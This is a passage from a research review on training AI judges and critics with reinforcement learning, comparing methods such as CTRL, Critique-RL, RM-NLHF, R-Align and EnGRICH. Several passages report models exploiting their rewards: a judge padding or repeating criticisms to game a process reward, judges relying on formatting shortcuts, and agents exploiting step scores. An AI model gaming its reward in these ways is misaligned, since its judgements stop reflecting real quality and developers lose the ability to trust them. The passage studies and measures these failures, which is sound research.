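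J1, trained with reinforcement learning, can also be compared fairly with EvalPlanner, trained with DPO, because both used the same starting models and the same pairs. At 70 billion parameters, J1 scored 1.7 points higher than EvalPlanner on PPE and 3.4 points higher on JudgeBench, but 0.5 points lower on RewardBench. At 8 billion parameters, J1 led by more, with scores 5.7 points higher on PPE and 11.8 points higher on JudgeBench. The smaller model may have needed training on its current mistakes more than the larger one did.

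Small score differences between versions of J1 are weak evidence that one version is better. When Whitehouse and colleagues changed the reward for a wrong verdict from 0 to −1, the 8-billion-parameter model's score fell from 73.4 to 70.8 on RM-Bench and rose from 42.0 to 44.9 on JudgeBench. GRPO subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, so both rewards produce the same advantages as long as every judgement contains a readable verdict. The score changes may therefore be mostly random variation between training runs.

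### Position bias

A judge has position bias if its verdict depends on which answer comes first. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct judged 67.4% of JudgeBench pairs correctly in one order and 42.3% in the other. Average accuracy can hide this bias. On PPE's checkable questions, the same model scored about 54% in each order but got only 30.2% of pairs right in both, not much better than the 25% expected from guessing.

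An ordinary verdict reward does little to correct this bias. Suppose the model can't distinguish the better answer from the worse one and picks the first 80% of the time. It will be right 80% of the time when the better answer comes first and 20% when it comes second, for an average of 50%. Picking at random gives the same average, so the bias doesn't lower the model's average reward. If the model always picks the first answer, all its verdicts on a pair get the same reward, which gives GRPO no training signal.

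Whitehouse and colleagues tried three remedies, including training the model on each pair in both orders and then adding a consistency reward. The model earns this reward only if it judges both orders correctly. In the example above, a model with the 80% bias would earn it 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%, of the time, compared with 25% for random choice, so the bias now lowers its expected reward.

They also trained a pointwise judge, which sees one answer at a time and gives it a score. This removes order altogether. The training data still consist of pairs, and the model earns a reward when it gives the better answer the higher score. Its weakness is that two answers can get the same score. The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter models:

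| Judge | PPE, right in both orders | PPE, changed verdict or tie | JudgeBench, right in both orders | JudgeBench, changed verdict or tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, compares two answers | 30.2 | 44.1 | 32.3 | 37.4 |
| J1, each pair in one random order | 38.3 | 36.7 | 36.6 | 32.9 |
| J1, each pair in both orders | 39.1 | 36.8 | 42.0 | 27.7 |
| J1, consistency reward | 43.9 | 28.7 | 45.4 | 26.0 |
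| J1, scores one answer at a time | 53.8 | 9.4 | 57.7 | 8.0 |

On the checkable questions in the PPE columns, scoring answers separately (pointwise) worked best, though part of its advantage existed before training. The untrained Llama model already got 42.9% of the PPE pairs right when it scored each answer separately. The advantage also shrank as the model got larger. At 70 billion parameters, the pointwise judge led 65.0 to 61.2 on PPE and tied at 60.0 on JudgeBench.

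DeepSeek-GRM reads all the answers together, so their order can still affect its judgement. When its researchers combined several judgements, they shuffled the answers before each one, which cancels some of the bias. This makes the combined verdict more reliable but doesn't correct the individual critiques.

### Shortcuts, unstable training and bad labels

Position bias is one of several ways to earn the reward without judging the answers well. Chen and colleagues found a worse shortcut in a widely used preference dataset. In one subset, about 30% of the data, the rejected answers always contained a stray formatting marker and the preferred answers never did. A model could have learned to earn the reward by looking for the marker, regardless of what it wrote in its critique. The researchers removed that subset, which fixed the problem they had noticed, but a verdict reward does not reveal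 shortcuts that nobody has found.

Training can also go wrong if the model drifts too far from where it started. With too small a penalty for drift, DeepSeek-GRM tended to collapse on certain kinds of test, including ordinary chat. The DeepSeek researchers chose the highest of the four penalties they tried. RM-R1 trained more stably when it first imitated a teacher, and without that step its reward dropped sharply near the end of training. All three teams tried or considered a separate reward for following the required format, but left it out of their main methods.

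None of these fixes makes the critique true, and *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* found that right verdicts often came with flawed critiques. An example that Chen and colleagues present as a success shows how this can happen. A user asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease, and RM-R1 sensibly makes accuracy its most important criterion. It then marks down one answer for including vision loss, which it treats as untypical of the disease. But sickle-cell disease can damage the retina, so this is a doubtful reason to reject the answer. The judgement would still earn the full reward because its verdict matches the label.

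The label can also be wrong. In an example from the DeepSeek study, a user complains that a chatbot's "real time" cryptocurrency prices are wrong. In one answer, the chatbot admits that it has no live data and explains where to find it. In the other, it gives a new list of supposedly current prices. DeepSeek-GRM preferred the honest answer, but the label favoured the new prices. The researchers count this as a failure because the model couldn't check the prices. But if the chatbot had no live data, the prices were probably invented, and a model trained on labels like this one would learn to prefer confidently invented answers and write critiques defending them.

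By 2026, researchers were extending these methods beyond text answers. *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (2026) describes R1-Reward, which judges answers about images and uses a modified reinforcement-learning algorithm to keep training stable. The paper reports much less work on judging agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. Existing judges for agents mostly score each step, and according to the paper, agents can learn to exploit such scores. A low score also doesn't show what went wrong or how to fix it.

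## The case for rewarding critiques that improve the answer

A critique can judge an answer correctly without helping anyone fix it. A more practical test is to have a language model revise the answer using the critique and reward the critic if the revision is better.

Supporters of this revision-based reward argue that it is hard to earn by luck. A critic that has to call a program correct or incorrect will often guess right, but a random suggestion rarely fixes a broken program. Like rewarding correct verdicts, this approach needs no example critiques. It does need a way to judge the revision, which is much easier for some tasks than for others.

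### One cycle with a faulty program

Unit tests make code the easiest case. Each test runs a program on a fixed input and compares the result with the expected output. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes a faulty program that is meant to count the substrings (stretches of consecutive characters) of a string of 0s and 1s that contain at most k zeros or at most k ones. The program counts the substrings that meet each condition separately and adds the two totals, so it counts a substring twice if it meets both. For the string "01" with k = 1, the substrings "0", "1" and "01" all meet both conditions, so the program returns 6 instead of 3.

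A training cycle on this program would go as follows:

1. The critic reads the task and the program, but not the tests, and writes a critique. The published critique points out that the program mishandles the overlap between the two conditions. It recommends going through every substring and checking whether either condition holds, and its verdict is "Incorrect".
2. The writer receives the task, its first program and the critique, and writes a new program. If it follows the advice, the new program returns 3.
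3. A sandbox, which is an isolated environment for running code, runs the new program on all the unit tests.
4. The critic earns a reward of 1 if the program passes every test and 0 if it fails any.

The published critique also includes the false claim that the program looks only at unbroken runs of 0s or 1s. The program considers mixed substrings too, and its only fault is the double counting. The critic would still earn the full reward if the new program passed. A revision-based reward can therefore reinforce an unsound critique, just as a verdict reward can.

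### CTRL: learning from test results

The method that Xie and colleagues built around this cycle is called CTRL. Let x be the task, y₀ the first program, c the critique and y the revised program. The critic Q learns to maximise the expected result of the tests:

J = Σ Q(c | x, y₀) · π(y | x, y₀, c) · R(y)

The sum runs over all possible critiques and revisions. The writer is π, and R(y) is 1 if the revised program passes and 0 otherwise. Only the critic changes during training. The reward is noisy because it depends on two random steps. For example, a good critique gets a reward of 0 if the writer makes a new mistake while following it. Xie and colleagues reduce the noise by using GRPO to compare eight critiques of the same program.

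The critic and the writer both start as Qwen2.5-Coder, a 32-billion-parameter model that is a poor critic of its own programs without further training. Before the main training, CTRL therefore gives the model test results to use while it writes critiques. If a program passes some tests and fails others, for example, the model gets the input, expected output and actual output from a failed test. It then learns to write the same critiques without the test results. This resembles Zhang and colleagues' use of reference solutions, except that the model learns from its own critiques.

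The table gives results on CodeContests, a set of difficult competition problems. All figures are percentages of the writer's programs.

| Source of the critique | Correct after revision | Wrong programs fixed | Right programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critique or revision | 7.88 | – | – |
| Untrained critic | 8.36 | 2.30 | 1.82 |
| Critic after the preparatory stage | 8.36 | 3.52 | 3.03 |
| CTRL | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 |
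| GPT-4o | 10.67 | 4.85 | 2.06 |
| Untrained critic that sees test results | 11.76 | 3.88 | 0.00 |

CTRL did as well without the test results as the untrained critic did with them. It fixed about as many programs as GPT-4o but broke fewer than half as many. After five rounds of critique and revision, 16.24% of the programs were correct. When GPT-4o wrote the programs for the same problems, CTRL's critiques raised its score from 20.61 to 23.03 in one round. But on LiveCodeBench, another set of programming problems, GPT-4o improved more with the untrained critic.

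The reward also leaves out whatever the tests don't measure. On LiveCodeBench, 16.61% of the programs revised with CTRL ran out of time, compared with 10.54% of the first attempts. This can happen when a critique advises going through every substring, which makes a program simpler but slower.

These critiques end with a verdict, so CTRL can also serve as a generative reward model. On JudgeBench, it judged each answer several times and picked the one it called correct more often. It chose the better answer in 64.3% of pairs, about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But the revision reward seems to have improved the critic's verdicts only a little. Xie and colleagues used an F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and misses, to measure how well the critic distinguished right programs from wrong ones. The score rose from 61.19 to 68.55 in the preparatory stage, when the critic learned from test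 results, and only to 69.10 after reinforcement learning.

### Helpful critics that misjudge answers

A critic needs two abilities. Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and helpfulness is the ability to give advice that improves an answer. They can come apart, and how much each one matters depends on the writer. Suppose a writer is right with probability p on its first attempt. If a right answer stays right with probability a, and a wrong answer becomes right with probability b, the accuracy after revision is

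p · a + (1 − p) · b

Xie and colleagues simulate a strong critic that keeps 90% of right answers right (a = 0.9) and fixes 30% of wrong ones (b = 0.3). This critic raises a writer's accuracy from 10% to 36%, but it lowers the accuracy of a writer that starts at 90% to 84%, because that writer has many more right answers to break than wrong ones to fix. GPT-4o's critiques also slightly lowered accuracy on MBPP+, a set of basic programming tasks of which Qwen2.5-Coder already solved 77.83%. The critiques fixed 3.81% of the programs and broke 4.18%.

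Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, investigated whether a revision reward teaches discrimination. They trained critics on grade-school mathematics with three versions of the reward:

- The first gave 1 for a correct revision and 0 for an incorrect one.
- The second subtracted the first answer's correctness from the revision's, so spoiling a right answer cost the critic a point.
- The third gave 1 for correcting a wrong answer but only 0.2 for leaving a right answer right.

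The first two rewards produced overcautious critics, which protected right answers but corrected few wrong ones. This similarity makes sense because the two rewards differ only by an amount that is the same for every critique of a given answer, so they rank those critiques identically. The third reward produced overeager critics, which corrected more wrong answers but also spoiled more right ones. In all three cases, the critic got better at recognising either right answers or wrong ones and worse at recognising the other kind.

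A revision reward can fail to penalize the critic for a wrong verdict. If the critic calls a right answer wrong, the writer may check its work and give the same answer again, and the critic still earns the full reward.

Xi and colleagues therefore train the critic in two stages. The first stage rewards only discrimination, so the critic earns 1 if its verdict on the answer is correct. This is outcome-only training applied to single answers. The second stage adds the revision reward:

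reward = (revision is correct) + β₁ · (verdict is correct) − β₂ · KL

The KL term penalises the critic for moving away from its first-stage version, and β₁ and β₂ set the weights. Training the critic doesn't require a stronger teacher, but both stages require an answer key.

The table compares the result with a critic that Xi and colleagues trained with CTRL's method. The writer and both critics are based on Qwen2.5-7B, and the tests are three sets of mathematics problems.

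| Test | First answers correct | Revised answers correct, CTRL | Revised answers correct, Critique-RL | Verdicts correct, CTRL | Verdicts correct, Critique-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 45.7 | 53.9 | 58.4 | 71.4 | 85.2 |
| GSM8K | 75.7 | 81.4 | 87.7 | 83.4 | 90.4 |
| AQuA | 63.4 | 65.0 | 65.8 | 71.7 | 78.1 |

The verdicts improved by 6 to 14 points and the revised answers by 1 to 6. With a smaller, 3-billion-parameter model, removing the verdict reward and the KL penalty from the second stage lowered verdict accuracy on MATH from 82.8 to 77.7 and revision accuracy from 48.6 to 47.3. Skipping the first stage lowered them less, to 79.7 and 47.6. That version also had half as much training, so the order of the stages may matter less than keeping the verdict reward throughout.

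*ProCrit* (2026), which detects sarcasm in posts with images, combines the rewards in a similar way. It rewards the critic for scoring right answers above wrong ones, and separately for feedback that leads to a verified correction. Feedback that changes nothing earns no extra reward, which discourages generic advice.

Helpfulness and discrimination differed most clearly in a test where the writer was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained to reason at length. It got 21.63% of TheoremQA's university-level problems right on its first attempt. With critiques from the CTRL-trained critic, it got 29.00% right, although only 21.25% of that critic's verdicts were correct. A critic that called every answer correct would have been right 21.63% of the time, so the CTRL critic may have been calling almost every answer correct. The Critique-RL critic got 51.13% of its verdicts right, but the writer's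 score with its critiques was only slightly higher, at 30.38%.

A strong writer can apparently improve an answer despite a bad critique, perhaps just because it gets a second attempt. When Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct was the writer, the CTRL-trained critic's verdicts were about equally poor, but the score rose by only 0.13 points. The reasoning model therefore probably accounted for much of the earlier gain of more than 7 points. The comparison doesn't show how much, because it doesn't include that model revising its answers without a critique.

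This is a serious limitation for reward modelling, because a critic that calls nearly every answer correct also gives nearly every answer the same score. That makes it useless both for best-of-N selection and as a reward for training a language model. A developer who looked only at the revised answers on TheoremQA would think the two critics were almost equally good.

### Corrections as a filter

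A correction can also show whether a critic correctly diagnosed the mistake it found. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a critic that identified the same faulty step as a human annotator in a problem about handshakes. But it misdiagnosed the error, and its corrected solution gave 22 handshakes instead of 12. A reward based only on finding the faulty step would not have penalized the wrong diagnosis.

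SCRIT uses corrections to filter critiques for supervised fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct receives a mathematics problem, a solution to criticise, and a different reference solution that reached the known answer. It analyses the reference, checks the other solution step by step, gives a verdict, and writes a correction. The same model then checks the correction without seeing the reference. SCRIT keeps the critique only if the model finds no errors, and trains the model to write such critiques without a reference.

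The reference solution matters because the model otherwise tends to approve whatever it reads. But the reference can also lead the model to approve every step and then reject the final answer because it differs from the reference. The check on the correction is meant to remove such critiques.

With SCRIT, the model could correct 50.0% of deliberately wrong solutions, up from 39.7%. The share of the model's own solutions that were right after critique and correction rose only from 61.7% to 62.9%. The F1 score for finding the first faulty step rose from 37.8 to 45.0. When the model wrote its training critiques without a reference, this score reached only about 38.7, so most of the improvement depended on the references. The check on corrections had a smaller effect, as removing it lowered the F1 score from 40.2 to 37.2 in an experiment with 10,000 training examples.

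SCRIT avoids external supervision only for its critiques, though Tang and colleagues describe the method as working without it. Seven other models wrote the solutions, including the reference solutions. A specialised mathematics model produced the answer key, and a separate reward model approved its answers. When people checked the answers to 100 problems, they found about 85% correct.

The filter also favours easy problems. About 92% of the critiques of grade-school solutions passed, compared with 27% for olympiad problems. The model therefore gets fewer examples of the problems that are hardest for it to critique, much as Critic-RM loses the preference pairs that its model misjudges.

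### Answers that no test can check

A story has no unit tests or answer key, so evaluating it requires preference judgements instead. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) has the writer revise an answer several times for each critique. The critique's reward depends on preference judgements comparing these revisions with the first answer. Using several revisions makes the reward less sensitive to one unlucky revision.

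But a better revision doesn't show that the critique caused the improvement. Even with an answer key, *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct and a second check finds the critique relevant and useful. Otherwise, training could include vague critiques that happened to come before a good revision.

Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, compared three rewards for critics of creative writing and research reports. The critic and the writer were both Qwen3-8B, and gpt-oss-120B, a much larger model, acted as the judge:

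- **Critique quality.** The judge reads the prompt, the first answer and the critique, and rates the critique on six criteria, such as whether it is specific and faithful to the answer. It never sees the revision. This is a process reward, since it assesses the critique itself.
- **Gain in the answer.** The judge compares the first answer with the revision without seeing the critique. The critic earns 1 if the revision is better, 0.5 if the two are about equal, and 0 if it is worse.
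- **Both together.** The judge sees everything. It rates whether the critique identifies a real weakness, whether the writer followed the advice, whether the targeted weakness improved, and whether the result still fits the prompt. It then gives an overall score from 1 to 10, called TAIScore, which is the reward.

The case for the combined reward is that a good critique may call for revisions the writer can't make. In one comparison, an 8-billion-parameter writer revised a martial-arts story using a critique from either a small critic or a larger one. The judge rated the larger critic's critique higher, 9.00 to 8.33, but rated how closely the writer followed it much lower, 3.50 to 8.75. The small critic's critique suggested a few separate changes, such as adding a rival. The larger critic's critique called for a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, motives, climax and ending, and the writer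 carried out only parts of it.

The table gives scores on WritingBench, a writing benchmark with an automatic evaluator. The writer's first answers averaged 72.33. The last column shows the writer's score after DPO training on pairs where the judge preferred the revision to the first answer.

| Source of the critique | Gain from one revision | Writer's score after training |
|---|---|---|
| No critique | +0.97 | – |
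| TAIScore critic's critique of a different answer | +0.55 | – |
| gpt-oss-120B, not trained as a critic | +1.49 | 75.41 |
| Critic trained on critique quality | +1.90 | 75.18 |
| Critic trained on gain in the answer | +2.11 | 75.63 |
| Critic trained on TAIScore | +2.78 | 75.96 |

Asking for a revision without a critique produced about a third of the TAIScore critic's gain, and nearly half the gain of the critic trained on improvement in the answer. A reward based on the revision alone therefore gives critiques credit for improvements that would have happened without them. The mismatched critiques did worse than no critique, which is good evidence that the content of the TAIScore critic's advice mattered.

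After training, the writer scored similarly with all three rewards on WritingBench. The differences were larger on HelloBench's creative-writing tasks, where it scored 45.14 with the gain reward, 49.75 with the quality reward and 53.78 with TAIScore. The gain reward beat the quality reward on WritingBench but lost to it on HelloBench, so the evidence for using both is clearer than the evidence for using either one alone.

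Updating the critic and the writer in turn for three rounds gave the best results, raising the WritingBench score to 76.72. As the writer improves, it makes different mistakes and can follow more demanding advice, so the critic has to adapt. In another experiment, critics trained to help a smaller writer were less useful to Qwen3-8B than one trained to help Qwen3-8B itself.

This dependence on the writer is awkward for reward modelling because an answer's quality doesn't depend on who will revise it, though advice may reasonably vary with the ability of whoever follows it.

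### A judge model in place of the tests

Kim and colleagues' three rewards don't use oracle critiques, but they all still depend on an outside model, gpt-oss-120B, to grade critiques and revisions. Grading is less demanding than writing critiques for another model to copy. When gpt-oss-120B wrote the critiques itself, the writer gained only 1.49 points from a revision, but gpt-oss-120B's grades trained a model about one fifteenth its size to write more useful critiques. A developer may therefore be able to use a judge that is not a very good critic.

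The judge can still be wrong, and the critic will learn to produce whatever it wrongly favors. Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8, a model from a different developer, score 800 of the revisions with the same instructions. On pairs where both judges picked a winner, they agreed 77.9% of the time. Guessing would give about 50%, so the grades don't just reflect one model's quirks. Both judges could still share a bias, such as favoring polished prose.

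Human judgements provide some independent support. Three annotators compared answers to 50 WritingBench prompts, and a majority of them preferred the writer trained with TAIScore to the one trained with gpt-oss-120B's critiques on 35 prompts, with 7 ties and 7 losses. The annotators did not compare the three rewards, so the ranking of those rewards depends entirely on automatic scores.

The dependence on the judge is even plainer when the judge is a scalar reward model. Xi and colleagues tried this with news summaries, using Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B to score both the first summary and the revision. Their critic also gave each summary a score from 1 to 10, and its average error, measured against the Skywork model's scores, fell from 2.77 points to 0.98. The critic had learned to predict those scores, including any mistakes in them. It could now explain its scores and suggest improvements,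 but it had no new information about which summaries people would prefer.

Kim and colleagues trained a critic that doesn't give a score. They prompt it only for concise, actionable feedback, and use gpt-oss-120B as the reward model to judge which revisions are good enough to train the writer.

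## The case for checking the critique as well as the verdict

Three studies from January and February 2026 made the same objection to outcome-only training. A judge comparing two answers has only two possible verdicts, so it can easily reach the right one for a bad reason, and training then rewards the bad reason along with the verdict.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* gives an example in which a reward model and a human reach the same verdict for different reasons. The question asks for the main causes of the French Revolution. The first answer lists an economic crisis, social inequality, Enlightenment ideas and the cost of helping the American revolutionaries. The second puts most of the blame on Louis XVI's weakness. The reward model rates both answers as factually correct and chooses the first for its structure. The human critique also favours the first, but because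 the second is historically inaccurate. Outcome-only training would give the model's judgement the full reward because its verdict matches the human's.

### Right verdicts from guesses

Outcome-only training doesn't catch lucky guesses, and neither did Zhang and colleagues' filter. If 60 of a model's 100 critiques are sound and lead to the right verdict, and the model guesses the verdict on the other 40, about 20 of those guesses will be right. About a quarter of its right verdicts, 20 of 80, would then rest on unsound critiques.

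A guess at the numerical answer to a mathematics problem is far less likely to be right than a guess at a verdict. If one guess in 1,000 were right, 40 guesses would produce 0.04 right answers on average, and nearly every right answer would come from sound work. This is why supporters of process rewards think a method that works well for mathematics may work poorly for judges.

Rewarding only the verdict can still discourage unsound critiques, even when some of them reach the right verdict by luck. Take ten judgements in the same proportions: six with sound critiques and right verdicts, two with unsound critiques but right verdicts, and two with both wrong. If a right verdict earns 1 and a wrong one 0, GRPO gives each right judgement an advantage of +0.5 and each wrong one −2. The advantages of the unsound critiques total +1 from the lucky verdicts and −4 from the wrong ones, so on average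 training discourages them, and the luck mostly adds noise.

The danger is greater when a bad reason predicts the label well, as the stray formatting marker did in the data Chen and colleagues examined. If people preferred the better-formatted answer in 90% of the training pairs, a model that praises formatting would earn more reward than one that checks the facts and gets 80% of its verdicts right.

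### How often right verdicts have unsound critiques

To measure the problem, researchers need a standard for a sound critique. HelpSteer3, a preference dataset in which people explained their choices in writing, gave them one. For *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, a language model picked out the decisive arguments in a human critique and a generated one, then counted how many matched. Precision is the share of the generated arguments that match a human one, recall is the share of the human arguments that the model found, and F1 combines them:

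F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

A critique counted as sound if its F1 was above 0.5. Suppose the human gives two decisive arguments and the model gives three, one of which matches. Precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.4, so the critique counts as unsound. With two matches, F1 would be 0.8.

By this measure, 26.10% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's right verdicts followed unsound critiques, as did 33.62% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44.24% of those from a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 model. On mathematics problems, invalid reasoning almost never led to a right answer. The measurements also fit the idea that the models were guessing when their critiques were unsound. Gemini chose correctly on about 82% of the HelpSteer3 pairs. If all its wrong verdicts had unsound critiques, as the study found nearly all did, its unsound critiques led to the right verdict about 54% of the time. For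 the RM-R1 model, the figure is about 45%.

The percentages depend heavily on the measure. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on HelpSteer3 and found unsound critiques behind only 12.4% of its correct verdicts, less than half the other estimate. In that study, Gemini 3 Pro combined the human reviews of each pair into one reference, then judged whether the tested critique identified the deciding reasons. Gemini 2.5 Pro may have been more likely to agree with these references because they were in its own family's style. Gemini 3 Pro's own rate was 5.6%, but it wrote the references and graded its own critiques.

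*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures rationale consistency, the share of a person's reasons that a model also gives. GPT-5 split human critiques from HelpSteer3 into separate, specific reasons, and the researchers kept examples with three to seven. Each tested model then listed its five main reasons. Another language model paired these with the human reasons, using each reason at most once, and scored every pair from 0 to 1. Rationale consistency is the total score divided by the number of human reasons, averaged over the examples.

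In one example, a user asks for advertisements for a product called Tips, based on the idea of playing a game in advance to relieve stress, with a "count limit 100". Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, both chose the answer that people preferred. Of the four reasons people gave, o3 matched three, including that the other answer broke the limit and never named the product. None of o3-mini's reasons matched; it praised the chosen answer for its emoji and for claiming to be under 100 characters. Across the whole test, the two models chose the right answer about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower.

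Wang and colleagues call this "deceptive alignment", but in AI safety the term usually describes a model that behaves well during training because it expects good behaviour to help it pursue a different goal. A judge that picks the right answer because of the answer's emoji need not have a hidden goal. It may have learned a shortcut that neither the training nor an accuracy test would expose.

### Rewards for agreeing with human critiques

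The remedy in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, called RM-NLHF, adds a process reward to the usual reward for a correct verdict:

| Judgement | Reward |
|---|---|
| Unreadable format | −1 |
| Wrong verdict | 0 |
| Right verdict, unsound critique | 1 |
| Right verdict, sound critique | 1 + λ |

The weight λ is between 0 and 1, so a lucky guess still gets some reward, but less than a right verdict with a sound critique. Scoring the critiques also lets GRPO learn from a pair when all the verdicts on it are right, because the critiques can still get different rewards.

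The researchers found that a language model needed the human critique to judge well whether a generated critique was sound. They labelled 49 generated critiques by hand and measured how often several automatic graders matched their labels. GPT-5 mini matched only 49% of the labels unaided, but 86% when it compared the decisive arguments with those in the human critique. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 73% to 92%. This is good evidence that human critiques contain information that a capable grader would otherwise miss. But with only 49 samples, the true accuracy of the GPT-5 mini grader that they chose for training could plausibly be between about 73% and 93%.

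Only 36,255 of the 164,062 training pairs had human critiques. For the rest, the researchers trained a scalar model, MetaRM, to predict the reward from the prompt, the two answers and the generated critique. MetaRM learned from the examples with human critiques and kept learning as the judge's critiques changed. In a smaller experiment, it worked about as well as having a human critique for every pair. Giving the extra reward only where human critiques existed did worse than giving none, perhaps because the same behaviour then received different rewards on the two kinds of example.

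The judge also learned to exploit the process reward. When the researchers measured only recall, it learned to make many criticisms so that some would match. After they switched to F1 and trained for longer, it began repeating the same criticism, and they had to tell the grader to score such critiques 0.

Across all seven benchmarks, the process reward raises the 7-billion-parameter RM-NLHF model's average accuracy from 0.616 to 0.634, a gain of about 1.9 percentage points. The main results list the higher average as 0.648, which would make the gain 3.2 points, but that average leaves out one benchmark. The model with the process reward scored higher than the one without it on every benchmark.

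The RM-NLHF judge's advantage was larger when choosing among programs. The base model's programs solved 77.1% of the problems in HumanEval+, a coding benchmark. When the outcome-only judge picked the program it rated best out of eight, the pass rate fell to 75.0%, while the RM-NLHF judge raised it to 86.0%. An ordinary accuracy score would barely show that the outcome-only judge was making the results worse.

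Wang and colleagues chose a stricter rule. They multiply the verdict reward by a score for the reasons, so a right verdict earns 0, the same as a wrong one, if none of its reasons match a human's. The score is average precision, which also depends on order, so the model earns more by putting the important reasons first. Suppose the human gives four reasons and the model's first and third reasons match. Precision is 1/1 after the first reason and 2/3 after the third, so the score is (1 + 2/3) / 4, or about 0.42. If the model's fourth and fifth reasons matched instead, the score would be (1/4 + 2/5) / 4, or about 0.16.

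With this reward, rationale consistency rose from 25% to 37%, whereas it had declined during outcome-only training. Accuracy also rose, to 87.1% on RM-Bench and 82.0% on JudgeBench, 3 and 7 points higher than with outcome-only training. But the extra reward carries more outside information than a label, so the gains could come partly from learning more about human preferences, not just from avoiding lucky guesses.

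### Unsound critiques and the models they train

A judge's reasons can matter even to a developer who only needs the right verdict. A language model in training will produce answers unlike those the judge learned from, and a shortcut that worked on the old answers may fail on the new ones. If a judge favours bullet points, the language model will learn to use them whether or not they help the user.

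The RM-NLHF paper tested this by training one language model with its own judge as the reward model and another with the outcome-only judge, then comparing their answers to the difficult prompts in Arena-Hard. Averaged over four outside judges, the model trained with RM-NLHF won 52.3% of the comparisons and lost 39.4%, with the rest tied. Its margin ranged from 5.5 points with Qwen3-Max as the judge to 23.3 with Gemini 3 Pro. It also wrote shorter answers, so the judges weren't just rewarding length.

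Lai and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that unsound critiques lead to worse language models. They compared two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracy was within a point of each other on three benchmarks. But on HelpSteer3, 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts rested on unsound critiques, compared with 59.0% of RRM-32B's. They then trained Qwen3-8B with each judge. The reward rose steadily in both cases, but the model trained with RRM-32B got much worse on outside tests, while the one trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving. However, RRM-32B comes from an older line of models than Qwen3-8B, and Malik and colleagues found that a mismatch between base models can spoil reinforcement learning on its own.

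Lai and colleagues propose R-Align, which rewards a judgement only if its verdict is right and its critique agrees with a reference critique. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the references, usually with access to the preference label, and the open-weight gpt-oss-120B checked for agreement during training. The references are oracle critiques, though the judge doesn't imitate their wording. The table shows each judge's results on HelpSteer3 and how a Qwen3-8B model trained with that judge scored on average across eight other tests. The Qwen3-8B model averaged 53.9 before training.

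| Judge | Right verdicts (%) | Right verdicts with unsound critiques (%) | Trained model's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, untrained | 72.9 | 45.8 | 58.1 |
| 8B, outcome-only | 72.9 | 44.6 | 57.6 |
| 8B, R-Align | 73.1 | 34.6 | 59.7 |
| 14B, untrained | 74.1 | 40.0 | 59.1 |
| 14B, outcome-only | 75.5 | 46.9 | 59.4 |
| 14B, R-Align | 76.3 | 29.2 | 61.7 |

R-Align reduced the share of unsound critiques at both 8 and 14 billion parameters and produced the best language models. The evidence that outcome-only training makes critiques worse is less consistent. Unsound critiques became more common on all three benchmarks at 14 billion parameters, but at 8 billion their share rose slightly on two and fell slightly on the third. Using the larger outcome-only judge for training also produced a slightly better language model than using the untrained judge, even though the outcome-only judge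 wrote more unsound critiques.

Lai and colleagues then compared how well two measures predict the trained model's score. Ordinary accuracy correlated with that score at only 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark, while the share of pairs with both a right verdict and a sound critique correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. However, the analysis covers only a handful of judges, and RRM-32B seems to influence it heavily. For the six judges in the table, the correlations are 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the combined measure. The combined measure still does better on every benchmark, but by a much smaller margin.

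### How EnGRICH uses key points

RM-NLHF reduces each human critique to a single number, so the judge never learns which argument it missed. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps more of the critiques' detail. Of its 60,000 training pairs, 12,000 have human critiques, again from HelpSteer3, and 48,000 have only preference labels. It also trains a rubric writer, which lists the key points that a good critique of a pair should cover, and a checker, which compares critiques with that list. The finished judge works without either one.

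Training has five parts:

1. **Prepare the rubric writer.** Qwen3.7-Max, a much stronger model, turns each human critique into a rubric of key points. One point might be "Response B's multiplication result is wrong." The rubric writer learns to produce these rubrics from the prompt and the two answers, without seeing the human critique or the label.

2. **Prepare the checker.** It learns to label every key point as matched, missing or incorrect. A point is incorrect if the critique contradicts it, for example by calling the multiplication right. Qwen3.7-Max supplies the example labels, and the checker doesn't change after this.

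3. **Score the judge's critiques.** The judge writes eight judgements of each pair. A right verdict earns 1 plus half the critique's Keypoint-F1 score, a wrong one earns 0, and an unreadable one earns −1.

4. **Retry when every verdict is wrong.** The judge gets one of its failed critiques back, along with the rubric and the checker's labels, and tries again. It isn't told which answer people preferred. If the new verdict is right, the retry replaces the failed judgement.

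5. **Keep improving the rubric writer.** It earns more reward when its rubrics give higher scores to critiques with right verdicts. On the 12,000 pairs with human critiques, it also has to rank critiques with equally correct verdicts in the same order as the human-based rubric does.

With m matched points, u missing ones and e incorrect ones, the score is

precision = m / (m + e)

recall = m / (m + u + e)

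Keypoint-F1 = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

Suppose a rubric has four points, and a critique matches two, omits one and contradicts one. Its score is 4 / (4 + 1 + 2), or about 0.57, so with a correct verdict the total reward is about 1.29. If the critique had omitted the contradicted point instead, its score would be 4/6, or about 0.67, so an error lowers the score more than an omission does.

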